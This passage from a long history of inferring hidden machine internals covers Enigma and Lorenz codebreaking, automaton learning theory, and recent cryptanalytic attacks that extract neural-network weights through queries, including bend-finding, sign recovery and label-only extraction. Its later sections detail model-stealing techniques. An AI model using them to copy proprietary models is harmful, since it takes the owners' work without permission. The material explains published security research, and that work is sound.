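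Once all three rotors are known, the reflector's wiring can be worked out from the machine's 13 letter swaps at a single position. Marks and Weierud, in *Recovering the Wiring of Enigma's Umkehrwalze A*, did this for the reflector that Rejewski had faced, because they knew of no surviving example and no published wiring. They used sample message openings from a wartime document by the mathematician Alan Turing, who worked on Enigma at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. At the first position, once the plugboard's effect is removed, Turing's machine swaps D with T. On the way in, the rotors carry D to A and T to E, so the reflector must join A to E. In the same way, the swap of M with G shows that the reflector joins L to F, and the swap of H with L shows that it joins M to C. The other ten swaps give the remaining pairs. A handwritten list from the Bletchley Park archives later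 confirmed all 13 pairs.

Rejewski still had to work out how far each rotor's faces were turned relative to each other, and at which letters the middle and left-hand rotors advanced. He did this largely by trial, deciphering parts of several messages from September and October with the stolen keys and adjusting the rotors until whole stretches came out without errors. The German instructions for the machine made this easier because they included a sample message with its real encipherment under a stated key, which he could use to check his reconstruction. Rejewski remarks that the Germans used a fictitious example in later editions.

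At the beginning of 1933 his colleagues Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki began reading the messages of those two months. According to Tuma, the Poles had a replica of the army machine by the end of January.

### Were the stolen keys necessary?

In his 1980 paper, Rejewski says he does not know whether the six equations can be solved without further data when S, N and Q are all unknown. The difficulty lay in the plugboard. In the document that Marks and Weierud used, Turing says that for a machine without one, about 100 messages a day would be enough to find the connections, provided the codebreaker knew the entry wiring.

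Whether the intercepts contain enough information to determine the wiring is a separate question from whether anyone in 1932 could have extracted it. A rough count of bits helps with the first question. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking out one of n equally likely possibilities takes log₂ n bits.

| Unknown | Possibilities | Bits |
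|---|---|---|
| Right-hand rotor N | 26! ≈ 4.03 × 10²⁶ | 88 |
| Combined reflector Q | 7,905,853,580,625 | 43 |
| Plugboard S | 100,391,791,500 | 37 |

The unknowns total about 168 bits, or 163 if the 26 equivalent versions of N count as one. Each of the permutations A to F, like Q, is one of 7.9 trillion possible pairings and can supply at most 43 bits. The six together can supply at most 257, a surplus of more than 90 bits over the 163 needed. This count assumes that a wrong combination of N, Q and S would produce six random alphabets, and the information in real equations can overlap, so it doesn't prove that one day's traffic determines the rotor. But the surplus is large enough that it very probably does, even without the stolen plugboard settings.

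By the same reasoning, the operators' lazy habits were not strictly needed either. They reduced 7,020 possible sets of permutations to one, which provided only about 13 bits of information. With the plugboard known, a codebreaker could have tested each set against the rotor equations and kept the one that satisfied them.

If the order of the entry disc is also unknown, it adds another 88 bits of unknowns and uses up nearly all of one day's surplus. A second day would help because it adds up to 257 bits of observation and only about 80 bits of new unknowns, for that day's plugboard and combined reflector. This fits Rejewski's remark that the disc's order could have been deduced.

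The obvious way to extract the information is to try every plugboard, compute UV, VW and the other products, and discard the plugboard if the products' cycle lengths differ. A modern computer could test all 100 billion plugboards in hours, but a person testing one a minute without a break would need about 190,000 years.

Rejewski knew of a shortcut that uses two days with the same rotor order and positions but different plugboards, S₁ and S₂. Behind the plugboard, the machine produces the same six alphabets on both days, so the product T = S₁S₂ turns each of the first day's permutations A to F into the corresponding one from the second day. Finding T is the same kind of puzzle as finding H, and it normally has one answer.

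The codebreaker then has to split T into the two plugboards. If T contains a cycle of two letters, one plugboard swaps them and the other leaves them alone, but T doesn't show which is which. A cycle of three letters takes one swap from each plugboard and can be split in three ways. Two plugboards with six swaps each usually give a T with 14 cycles, which can be split in at most 924 ways. The worst case is twelve cycles of two letters, where the codebreaker has to choose which six belong to the first plugboard. Putting all 924 candidates through the rotor equations by hand would be very tedious but possible. A wrong candidate will nearly always fail the test of cycle lengths.

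Such a pair of days also has to occur. The rotors have 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 combinations of order and position, and Rejewski expected a matching pair within several hundred days. If every combination is equally likely each day, the chance of a match passes one half after about 380 days. By December 1932 the army had been using Enigma I for some 900 days, so several matching pairs had probably occurred, but the Poles could have used a pair only if they had intercepted enough messages on both days. They would have recognised a candidate pair by the matching cycle lengths of the two days' characteristics, which do not depend on the plugboard. Different rotor settings can share the same cycle lengths, so some candidates would have been false.

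Lawrence (2005), in *Factoring for the Plugboard*, examines whether Rejewski's proposal was feasible. The count above suggests that it was, for a team with time and good intercepts. Rejewski called the approach imperfect and laborious. He doubted that the head of the Cipher Bureau would have kept several people on it for long with no certainty of success, since the Bureau had already come close to dropping Enigma more than once. He concluded that the French material had been the decisive factor.

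## 1941–1994: What can be learned of a sealed machine in general

Rejewski knew the general design of the Enigma and had to find its wiring. In 1941 codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to work out both the design and the internal details of another German machine, the Lorenz SZ40, which enciphered teleprinter messages on an army radio link between Vienna and Athens. They called the traffic Tunny, and none of them saw the machine until the war in Europe ended.

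### A machine nobody had seen

A teleprinter transmits each letter as five signals, each either on or off. The Lorenz machine generated a long sequence of letters, called the key stream, and added one of them to each letter of the message, signal by signal. The sum of two signals is on if they differ and off otherwise. With 1 for on and 0 for off, J is 11010 and S is 10100, so J + S is 01110, which is C. Adding S again gives back J, so the receiver needed only a second machine that generated the same key stream.

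If an operator sends two messages with the same key stream, adding the two intercepts cancels the key stream and leaves the sum of the two original texts. A codebreaker can then guess a word in one text and check whether readable German appears in the other.

On 30 August 1941 an operator made this mistake with two very long messages. *General Report on Tunny* (Michie and Good, 2001), a history by members of one of the Bletchley sections that attacked the cipher, explains that he had typed the same message twice by hand, with different spacing, misspellings and corrections. The two versions slowly drifted more than a hundred letters apart, so what the codebreaker, John Tiltman, had already read in one predicted what came next in the other. In *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*, Tiltman recalls that he finished in about ten days and obtained 3,976 letters of key stream. He could tell which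 text belonged to which intercept only when the shorter message ended, because the sum of two texts doesn't show this.

The Bletchley research section then spent about four months on the key stream without progress. Michie and Good blame the mistaken hypothesis that each of the five signals was a sum of repeating patterns with short periods.

In *FISH and I*, William Tutte describes how he got further. Each message began with twelve letters that seemed to give the starting positions of twelve wheels. Eleven of the letters took 25 different values and the last took only 23, so he considered periods of 25 and 23. To test both at once, he wrote out the first signal of every key letter in seven rows of 23 × 25 = 575 and looked for patterns that recurred directly below one another. He had little faith in the idea but "thought it best to seem busy". He found few vertical repeats but many diagonal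 ones, with the pattern one place further left in the next row. The patterns were therefore repeating at an interval of 574, which is 2 × 7 × 41, and a width of 41 worked even better.

The first signal was the sum of the outputs of two wheels. The chi wheel had 41 positions and moved with every letter. The psi wheel had 43 positions but sometimes stood still, so its output never quite repeated. These pauses kept the psi contribution the same from one letter to the next about three-quarters of the time, so a change in the key stream usually meant a change on the chi wheel. The key stream gives about 97 pairs of consecutive signals for each of the 41 places on the chi wheel. The chi pattern changes at a place if the two signals differ in most of its pairs, and stays the same if they match in most. A codebreaker can choose an arbitrary value for the first position and work out the rest of the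 pattern from these changes.

The rest of the section joined in and separated the other four signals. They found five chi wheels, five psi wheels that moved or paused together, and two more wheels that controlled the pauses. The wheel patterns remained ambiguous because swapping on and off in both wheels of a chi-psi pair leaves their sum unchanged, so the five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 equivalent versions. Michie and Good thought this mattered very little, since every version deciphers the same messages.

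Tutte and his colleagues had worked out an architecture from output alone, but they relied on assumptions. They expected the machine to use wheels, whose patterns repeat. The twelve wheels also had only 501 on-off settings in total, far fewer than the 19,880 signals in the key stream. There were about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations of wheel positions, and if each had produced an unrelated letter, the team could have learned nothing about the next letter from the 3,976 they had.

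The codebreakers also needed two German errors, a repeated message and badly chosen psi patterns with too many long runs of one signal. Tutte thought that neither would have been enough alone. In 1942 a new message pair yielded about 1,000 letters of key stream, but his method failed because the Germans had improved the patterns.

### Moore's experiments

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asked what experiments can reveal about a sealed machine when the experimenter knows nothing about its parts. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) he considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and each state produces an output. The experimenter can see the outputs but not the states.

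For example, take a box with two keys, a and b, and a lamp that is on exactly when the last two presses were both b. Three states are enough to build it, one each for zero, one, and two or more b's in a row. A four-state version could split the last state in two and alternate between the halves for as long as b is pressed. The lamp would respond identically to every sequence of presses, so no experiment could tell the two boxes apart, and experiments in general can identify a machine only up to equivalence. Moore showed that, in machines that can get from any state to any other, as this one can, merging all such duplicate states leaves a smallest machine that is unique apart from the names of its states.

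An experiment can also destroy the evidence it was meant to collect. Suppose a machine is in one of three states, all with the lamp off. Pressing button a sends states 1 and 3 to the same state, and pressing button b sends states 1 and 2 to the same state. For any two of the three states, some experiment can tell them apart. But no single experiment can distinguish all three starting states, because the first press always erases one of the differences. A second copy of the machine, or a reset button, solves this problem.

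Moore also proved that no finite experiment is enough unless the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states. After 1,000 presses, the box might still contain a counter that changes its behaviour at press 1,001. But if each machine has at most n states, any two that behave differently will do so in fewer than 2n presses. One can prove this by grouping the states of both machines, at most 2n in total, by whether the lamp is on, then regrouping them by what the lamp does after one more press, then after two, and so on. Once a round splits no group, no later round can, so every round before that must split at least one. There can be at most 2n groups, so the splitting ends in fewer than 2n rounds.

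An experimenter who knows that the box has at most three states can identify it completely by trying all 63 sequences of up to five presses. For 20 states, the same approach takes about 1.1 trillion sequences.

Cleverer choices often reduce the number, but not always. A lock with 42 states, for example, might open only if the first 40 presses after a reset are right. There are again about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, and each failed attempt rules out one. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) mentions functions of this kind, which return "yes" for only one input, among the simple ones that nobody can learn efficiently from such queries alone.

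### Given data and chosen queries

Moore's experimenter chooses the inputs, whereas Mark Gold considered an investigator who receives a fixed list of inputs and outputs and wants the smallest machine that fits it. The teaching note *minimum inferred finite state automaton* (2016) states the question as whether some machine with at most a given number of states agrees with the data. Gold proved in 1978 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems and prove P = NP. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that the problem remains NP-hard even if the machine may be larger than the smallest by any fixed polynomial factor.

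The difficulty depends on which data the investigator happens to get. If the list contains every sequence up to a given length, Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yan Barzdin's method finds the smallest machine in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the list. Dana Angluin showed that the problem becomes hard again when a small fixed fraction of the sequences is missing.

In 1987 Angluin published an algorithm, L*, for an investigator who can choose the inputs. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query resets the machine, enters a sequence and reads the output. An equivalence query proposes a complete machine and receives either a confirmation or a counterexample, which is a sequence on which the proposal and the real machine differ. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a streamlined version. It keeps a list of sequences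 that lead to different states and a list of endings that tell those states apart. (In Angluin's original table, which the slides *Learning with queries* define, beginnings label the rows and endings label the columns.)

Suppose L* has to find the three-state box described above, given only that it has keys a and b and a lamp. At first the only ending is the empty one, which means looking at the lamp without pressing any more keys. The lamp is off after a reset, after a and after b. Because all three observations are the same, L* proposes a one-state machine whose lamp never lights. This machine fits the observations, and only the equivalence query reveals the error, by returning the counterexample bb.

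The algorithm now looks for the place where the proposal went wrong. The proposed machine is in the same state after b as after a reset. On the real box, one more b lights the lamp in the first case but not in the second. The sequence b must therefore lead to a second state, and "press b once more" joins the list of endings. The algorithm then tries both keys from every state it has found:

| Keys pressed after a reset | Lamp now | Lamp after one more b | State |
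|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | 1 |
| a | off | off | 1 |
| b | off | on | 2 |
| ba | off | off | 1 |
| bb | on | on | 3 (new) |
| bba | off | off | 1 |
| bbb | on | on | 3 |

The row for bb matches neither earlier state, so it becomes a third, and the algorithm tries both keys from there. Every row now matches a known state, and the table shows where each key leads. From state 2, for example, a leads back to state 1 and b leads to state 3. An equivalence query confirms that the second proposal is correct. The run needed two equivalence queries and the lamp's response to eleven different sequences.

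L* never produces more states than the real machine has, because rows that differ must belong to different states of that machine. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state. For a machine whose smallest version has m states and k keys, the algorithm needs at most m equivalence queries and m²(1 + k) membership queries to fill the table, plus a few membership queries for each counterexample. For the lock with 42 states, that is roughly 5,500 membership queries instead of a trillion. The reduction comes from the equivalence query, since any counterexample to "the lock never opens" must start with the combination.

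An investigator can't put equivalence queries to a sealed machine. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) replaces them with random tests. If a proposal is wrong on at least 1 per cent of inputs, it has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent random tests. This method gives a machine that is probably right about most inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. But a proposal that the lock never opens would pass practically any number of random tests, although it is wrong about the one combination that opens it.

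Rejewski and Tutte could not choose their machines' inputs. Gold's theorem does not rule out their success, because it concerns the worst possible data and machines with no known plan. Their data happened to have the structure that an experimenter would have wanted. Rejewski had the doubled message keys, and Tiltman had two texts enciphered with the same key stream. Rejewski also knew the Enigma's plan and had a rough substitute for an equivalence query, since a garbled stretch in a trial decipherment was a counterexample that also showed where to look for the error.

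### Machines that hide behind cryptography

Gold's result concerns only finding the smallest machine, and leaves open whether an investigator could find some other rule that predicts the outputs. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that for some simple machines, finding such a rule from examples is also infeasible, whatever form the rule takes, provided that standard cryptography is secure.

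Their argument turns a cipher into a learning problem. In the RSA cipher, a public key lets anyone encrypt a number x as another number y, but recovering x from y takes a secret exponent. Suppose each training example contains y and some of its powers, labeled with the last binary digit of x. Anyone can produce such examples by picking x and encrypting it with the public key. A fairly small circuit with the secret exponent built in can compute the label by multiplying the right powers of y together. If an efficient learning method could predict the labels noticeably better than a coin toss, an eavesdropper could generate examples, run the method on them and apply the resulting rule to someone else's encrypted message. This would break RSA, because cryptographers had already shown how to recover all of x from a slight advantage in guessing its last digit. Kearns and Valiant extended the result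 to finite-state machines by repeating the input many times, so that a machine with little memory could process it in several passes.

The result assumes that at least one of three problems has no efficient solution on an ordinary computer, even if the method may make random choices and fail on most instances. The problems are inverting RSA without the secret key, factoring products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and recognising which numbers are squares modulo such a product. An efficient solution is one whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The assumption is limited to ordinary computers because a large quantum computer could solve all three problems efficiently.

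The conclusion also applies only to methods that must work for every machine in the class and every source of examples. A particular machine may be easy to learn, and so may a class of machines when the examples come from a convenient source. The result does not cover investigators who choose their inputs, and L*, which does choose them, can learn finite-state machines. However, in 1991 Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved, under the same assumptions, that choosing inputs does not help in general with some richer classes. One such class is threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. So if the cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient method can learn every neural network from queries, and any guarantee has to be limited to certain kinds of network.

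### When outputs determine the weights

For neural networks, the first question is whether complete knowledge of the outputs would determine the weights, however hard they were to find. Héctor Sussmann answered this for a common kind of small network in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992). His networks have one layer of hidden units between input and output. Each unit computes tanh(w·x + b), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The network multiplies the results by output weights c and adds them up.

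Sussmann required the network to be minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. This excludes three cases. A unit with c = 0 contributes nothing, a unit with w = 0 only adds a constant, and two units whose w and b are both equal or both opposite can merge into one. If none of these occurs, the outputs determine the weights up to two symmetries. Reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing all the signs of a unit, because c·tanh(w·x + b) equals −c·tanh(−w·x − b). A network with three hidden units therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent sets of weights. A ReLU network has infinitely many because of the rescaling shown earlier. That rescaling does not work for tanh, because doubling the inner weights changes the shape of the curve.

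Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended the result to networks with any number of tanh layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993), and Fefferman published a full proof in 1994. The outputs also determine the architecture (the number of layers and the number of units in each). The symmetries are again reordering units within a layer and reversing signs. The theorem's conditions exclude coincidences such as weights equal to zero, two units in a layer whose constants b have the same size, and certain weights whose ratio is a simple fraction. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy these conditions with probability one.

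The proof extends the network's function from real to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at regularly spaced points. For a single unit tanh(2x − 6), these points lie on the vertical line through x = 3, spaced π/2 apart. The spacing implies that w is 2 or −2, and the line's position then implies that b is −6 or 6. In a deeper network, the infinities added by a later layer accumulate around those of an earlier one, and Fefferman used this pattern to separate the layers. Unlike Moore, he needed no limit on the size of the hidden machine. Complete knowledge of the outputs includes infinitely many exact values, and because the exact values of a function built from tanh on any small interval of inputs determine it everywhere, the function cannot contain a hidden counter.

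An investigator with a real network has a finite number of rounded outputs and cannot feed it complex numbers. Estimating the complex values from real measurements can greatly magnify tiny errors. The theorems also don't specify which inputs to try, how many are enough, or how long the calculation will take. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, classify Fefferman and Markel's theorem as a result about identifiability from the full input-output map. They also separate identifiability from recovery in their own work, where one theorem shows that the outputs determine the parameters and a separate algorithm finds them.

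Even very small networks with different weights can give almost the same outputs. Two examples are 10 tanh(x) − 9 tanh(x + 0.001) and 5 tanh(x) − 4 tanh(x + 0.00225). Both satisfy Sussmann's conditions, and no symmetry turns one into the other, so exact outputs would distinguish them. But their outputs never differ by more than 0.000005, and an interface that rounded to four decimal places would return nearly identical numbers for both. The methods that later recovered weights in practice worked on ReLU networks, where each unit creates a sharp corner that ordinary queries can locate.

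## 2020–2026: Recovering the weights of ReLU networks

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used the sharp bends that ReLU neurons put in a network's output to recover the weights of small networks with errors below 0.00000001.

Carlini and colleagues argued that extracting a network's weights is really a codebreaking problem. A modern block cipher alternates linear steps, which mix the data, with fixed nonlinear ones, and a ReLU network alternates weighted sums with ReLU. In both cases the attacker knows the nonlinear steps and wants the secret numbers in the linear ones. Sending chosen inputs to a network is like a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker gets the machine to encipher texts he has picked. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, and since nobody designs neural networks to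 do so, Carlini and colleagues thought it would be "deeply surprising" if they did. Networks also lack a cipher's main protection, which is that changing one bit of the input scrambles the whole output. A small change to a ReLU network's input has a proportional effect on the output until some neuron switches on or off.

### Reading weights from bends

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons, f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1). An investigator who can see only the outputs finds three straight stretches:

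| Input x | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 0 | 0 |
| From −1 to 0.5 | −x − 1 | −1 |
| Above 0.5 | 5x − 4 | 5 |

Each neuron causes one bend, at the input where its weighted sum is zero. The slope changes by −1 at x = −1 and by 6 at x = 0.5. To measure such a change, the investigator picks a small step ε and computes the second difference [f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x)] / ε, which is zero on a straight stretch. At x = 0.5 with a step of 0.1, the outputs are f(0.6) = −1, f(0.4) = −1.4 and f(0.5) = −1.5, so the second difference is (−1 − 1.4 + 3) / 0.1 = 6.

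To find a bend, the investigator compares the slopes at two inputs. If the slopes differ, there is a bend between the inputs, and repeatedly halving the interval narrows down its location. Extending the two straight lines until they meet is quicker. Starting from x = 0 and x = 1, the lines −x − 1 and 5x − 4 meet at 0.5, and the network's output there is −1.5, as both lines predict. This shortcut can fail if the interval contains several bends. Starting from −2 and 2, the lines 0 and 5x − 4 meet at 0.8, where the output is 0, as both lines predict, but there is no bend. Carlini and colleagues call such cases pathological and did not encounter them in practice. A second difference at 0.8 would be zero, which would expose the mistake.

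The expressions 3·ReLU(2x − 1), 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(6x − 3) are the same function, with a bend at x = 0.5. The position of the bend fixes the ratio between the 2 and the −1, and the change in slope fixes the product 3 × 2 = 6, but inputs and outputs cannot determine the 3 and the 2 separately. This is the rescaling symmetry described earlier, and each neuron can be rescaled by a different positive factor. The other main symmetry is again that the neurons can be reordered.

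Rescaling a neuron by a negative factor changes the function. The neuron 3·ReLU(1 − 2x) also bends at 0.5 with a slope change of 6, but it is active to the left of the bend instead of the right. For two neurons, the four possible combinations of signs would give slopes of 0, −6, 1 and −5 at the far left. The observed slope is 0, so both neurons must be inactive there, which determines their signs.

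### More inputs and more layers

With two inputs, a first-layer neuron switches along a line instead of at a point. With three inputs it switches on a plane, and with more it switches on a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1), the network multiplies the result by 4, and the investigator has found a bend at (1, 1). The second difference there is 8 if only x₁ changes, 12 if only x₂ changes, and 4 if both change together. The sizes of the two weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to 3. Their signs must be opposite, because changing both inputs gives the difference between 12 and 8. The weighted sum must be zero at (1, 1), which gives the constant. The investigator now knows 2, −3 and 1 up to a common factor, whose sign is still unknown.

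If the layer has no more neurons than inputs, an attacker can usually change the input to raise or lower this neuron's sum by a set amount without changing the other neurons' sums. One of the two changes has no effect on the output, because the neuron is inactive on that side, and this reveals the sign. Layers with more neurons than inputs, which Carlini and colleagues call expansive, don't allow this, so the 2020 attack tries every combination of signs in the layer.

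In a deeper network, the attack finds bends from all layers mixed together. A first-layer neuron switches between on and off at a single hyperplane across the whole input space, but the corresponding surface for a deeper neuron folds wherever it meets an earlier neuron's. The attack therefore calculates candidate weights at many bends as if they all belonged to the first layer. Bends from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, while bends from deeper neurons give inconsistent results, which the attack discards.

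Once the investigator has the first layer, she can compute its outputs for any input, so she "peels off" that layer and attacks the second in the same way. She has less control over the second layer's inputs, because ReLU never outputs a negative number and on average half of the neurons output zero. She can't learn the weights attached to those zeros from a single bend, so she recovers each neuron's weights by combining overlapping partial results from several bends. After the last hidden layer, only a weighted sum remains, which she finds by solving linear equations.

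Errors in the recovered weights grow from layer to layer. The first-layer weights are accurate to about 10⁻⁶, but by the second layer the error can reach 10⁻⁴, which is enough to make the third layer unrecoverable. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the rough weights to predict where a neuron's bends should be, found the real bends nearby with more queries, and solved for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

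Their largest target was a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. The attack took under an hour and about three million (2²¹·⁵) queries, or roughly 30 per parameter. In the range of inputs they examined, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸. They also compared the weights, after matching up the neurons and their scales. The networks with several hidden layers were much smaller, with at most 40 neurons in a layer and about 4,000 parameters.

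### Finding the signs in polynomial time

Trying every combination of signs is feasible for a layer of 20 neurons, which has about a million, but not for one of 256. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine the signs one neuron at a time, so the work grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

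The main technique is called the neuron wiggle. At a bend of the chosen neuron, the attacker looks for a small change of input that affects this neuron's sum much more than the others', then makes the change in both directions. The neuron is active on one side and passes the change on, while ReLU blocks it on the other, so the output usually moves more on the active side. The other neurons also respond a little and can sometimes reverse the result, so the attack repeats the test at about 200 bends of the same neuron and combines the evidence. For the first and last hidden layers, the attack uses separate methods that solve systems of linear equations.

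Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. A computer with 256 cores found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes. The experiment recovered only the signs, not the full set of weights. The rest of the attack already took polynomial time, so the new technique removed the known exponential step, but small errors could still accumulate over eight layers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack combining both steps had by then handled at most 100 hidden neurons.

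### Extraction from labels alone

These attacks need the network's exact numerical output. Many classifiers return only the predicted class, such as "dog" or "car", and the 2020 paper lists this among the defences that would easily break its attack.

Labels can reveal much less than numerical outputs. If the one-input network above returned "yes" when its output is positive and "no" otherwise, the answer would change only at x = 0.8. Neither bend would be visible, and a network with no hidden neurons could give the same labels for every input. With more inputs, however, the boundary between two classes has a shape. For three inputs, it is a surface of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper, and it folds where it crosses the plane on which some neuron switches.

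The attack by Carlini and colleagues looks for these folds. It starts with two inputs that have different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them until it reaches the boundary. It then follows the boundary in a straight line until the boundary turns away, and measures the tilt on both sides of the fold. The fold, where the two flat pieces meet, lies in the neuron's plane. Infinitely many planes contain any one fold, but two folds in different directions from the same first-layer neuron determine its plane, which gives the neuron's weights up to a constant factor.

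To find the sign, the attack moves the input away from the fold on each side and measures how far it gets before another neuron switches. The next switch tends to come sooner on the side where the neuron is active, because an active neuron passes changes on to later layers. As before, the attack combines many of these measurements to decide the sign.

An earlier label-only attack by Chen and colleagues had recovered at most four hidden neurons. Carlini and colleagues reported extracting a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons in four layers, using polynomially many queries and polynomial time.

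### Privileged access and matching predictions

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, built on the code for the label-only attack and found six operations in it that use information an attacker with only labels would not have:

| Step of the attack | Information the code reads |
|---|---|
| Detecting the boundary | Difference between class scores |
| Refining a point on the boundary | Exact slopes of the scores |
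| Grouping folds by neuron | Activity of the hidden neurons |
| Starting on a deeper layer | True weights of the earlier layers |
| Scaling and checking a recovered neuron | That neuron's true weights |
| Finding the signs | True weights and constants |

The code also contains versions of the second and third steps that do not use this information. When Biswas and colleagues switched off the first kind of access on a very small network, the number of neurons with acceptable weights fell from 142 to 24 out of 256. They stress that the result concerns one implementation and does not prove that labels are insufficient. But an attack that receives the true weights of the earlier layers avoids the accumulation of errors, one of the main difficulties in a deep network. Experiments with this help support the individual steps of the method, but do not show that someone with only labels could recover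 nearly a million weights.

Biswas and colleagues gave their own attack similar help and reported it openly. They then trained the partly recovered networks on the original networks' labels to complete them. In 40 runs on their two smallest targets, the copies gave the same label as the original for 98.90 to 99.92 per cent of 5,000 new inputs. On two CIFAR-10 networks, agreement was only 56.40 and 58.29 per cent.

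Even high agreement doesn't establish that the weights match. Without access to the true weights, the sign search found less accurate signs, but final agreement stayed high. The later training could presumably make up for some of the wrong signs. Labels also allow more symmetries than numerical outputs do. Doubling every class score leaves the label unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every score, even if that amount varies with the input. The 5,000 inputs may also all miss the places where two networks differ, just as random tests can miss the one combination that opens a lock.

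### Neurons that never switch and numbers that round

Both kinds of attack depend on observing each neuron switch on or off. In the one-input example, an investigator who could enter only positive numbers would never reach the bend at −1, so she could not tell the second neuron from the straight line −x − 1. In a deep network, a similar problem can arise even if she can enter any number, because the earlier layers limit which values reach the later ones.

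In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) call a neuron dead if it is practically always inactive and persistent if it is practically always active. The copy can leave out dead neurons because they contribute nothing. A persistent neuron contributes to the next layer, so if the attack leaves it out, the equations for that layer's weights are wrong, and a single such neuron can stop the attack.

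To see how common the problem is, Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. In each layer they looked for the neurons that were most rarely active or most rarely inactive. The probability that such a neuron was in its rare state fell exponentially with depth. They also searched for a million folds and found that the number belonging to each neuron was roughly proportional to its chance of switching. If a neuron is inactive for only one input in ten billion, an attacker can therefore expect to need billions of attempts to find one of its folds.

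Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no always-active neurons in their trained networks, which had eight hidden layers, so the problem may be mild at moderate depth. But the polynomial-time claim holds only if every neuron that matters switches on and off often enough. Some such condition was likely, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can learn every neural network from queries.

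Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy they call cross-layer extraction. The attacker cannot find any folds produced by a persistent neuron, but can find folds produced by neurons in the next layer. The positions of those folds depend on what the persistent neuron contributes, so the attack uses them to recover its effect. The resulting copy matches the original's outputs as long as the persistent neurons stay active and the dead ones inactive, but it may be wrong on the very rare inputs that switch them.

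Rounding is a second obstacle. The attacks assume the network computes with 64-bit numbers, but many models use 16 bits. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose the output is about 10 at a bend x where the slope changes by 6. With a step of ε = 0.001, f(x + ε) + f(x − ε) − 2f(x) is only 0.006, which rounding can erase. A larger step gives a stronger signal, but in a large network it is more likely to cross a second bend.

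Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, conclude that the bend-based attacks do not apply to the larger image networks they studied, which use 16-bit numbers and have expansive layers. They instead simulated an attack that infers weights from a chip's power consumption, with no measurement noise. Fewer than ten measurements revealed the key of AES, a standard cipher, but even simple networks could require more than 150,000, partly because different weights can produce the same rounded sum. Ordinary rounding can therefore protect the exact weights by accident, which weakens the argument that networks must be easy to break because nobody designed them to resist. However, the simulations also showed that making a copy with similar accuracy takes far fewer measurements.

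The method also depends on the shape of the nonlinear function. It extends to functions with several sharp bends, but smooth ones such as tanh have no point at which a neuron suddenly switches.

### Recovering an unknown architecture

The attacks described so far also assume that the attacker knows the architecture. She needs the number of neurons in a layer, for example, to decide how many of the recurring sets of weights to keep. In September 2026 two groups showed how to attack certain kinds of network without this knowledge.

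Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, considered networks in which every neuron receives the outputs of the whole previous layer. Their attack guesses the number of neurons in a layer, starting from one, and checks each guess against the next layer. Suppose the layer has 20 neurons and the guess is 23. The next layer receives nothing from the three extra neurons, which don't exist, so the weights recovered for it end in three zeros. If the guess is right or too small, no such zeros appear.

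Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, have a more complicated plan. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights, called a kernel, at many positions in the image. Each position acts as a separate neuron, with the kernel's weights on one patch of the image and zeros everywhere else. A one-dimensional example has the kernel (2, −1, 3) moving along six inputs one place at a time:

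| Kernel position | Weights on the six inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, −1, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2, −1, 3, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2, −1, 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 2, −1, 3 |

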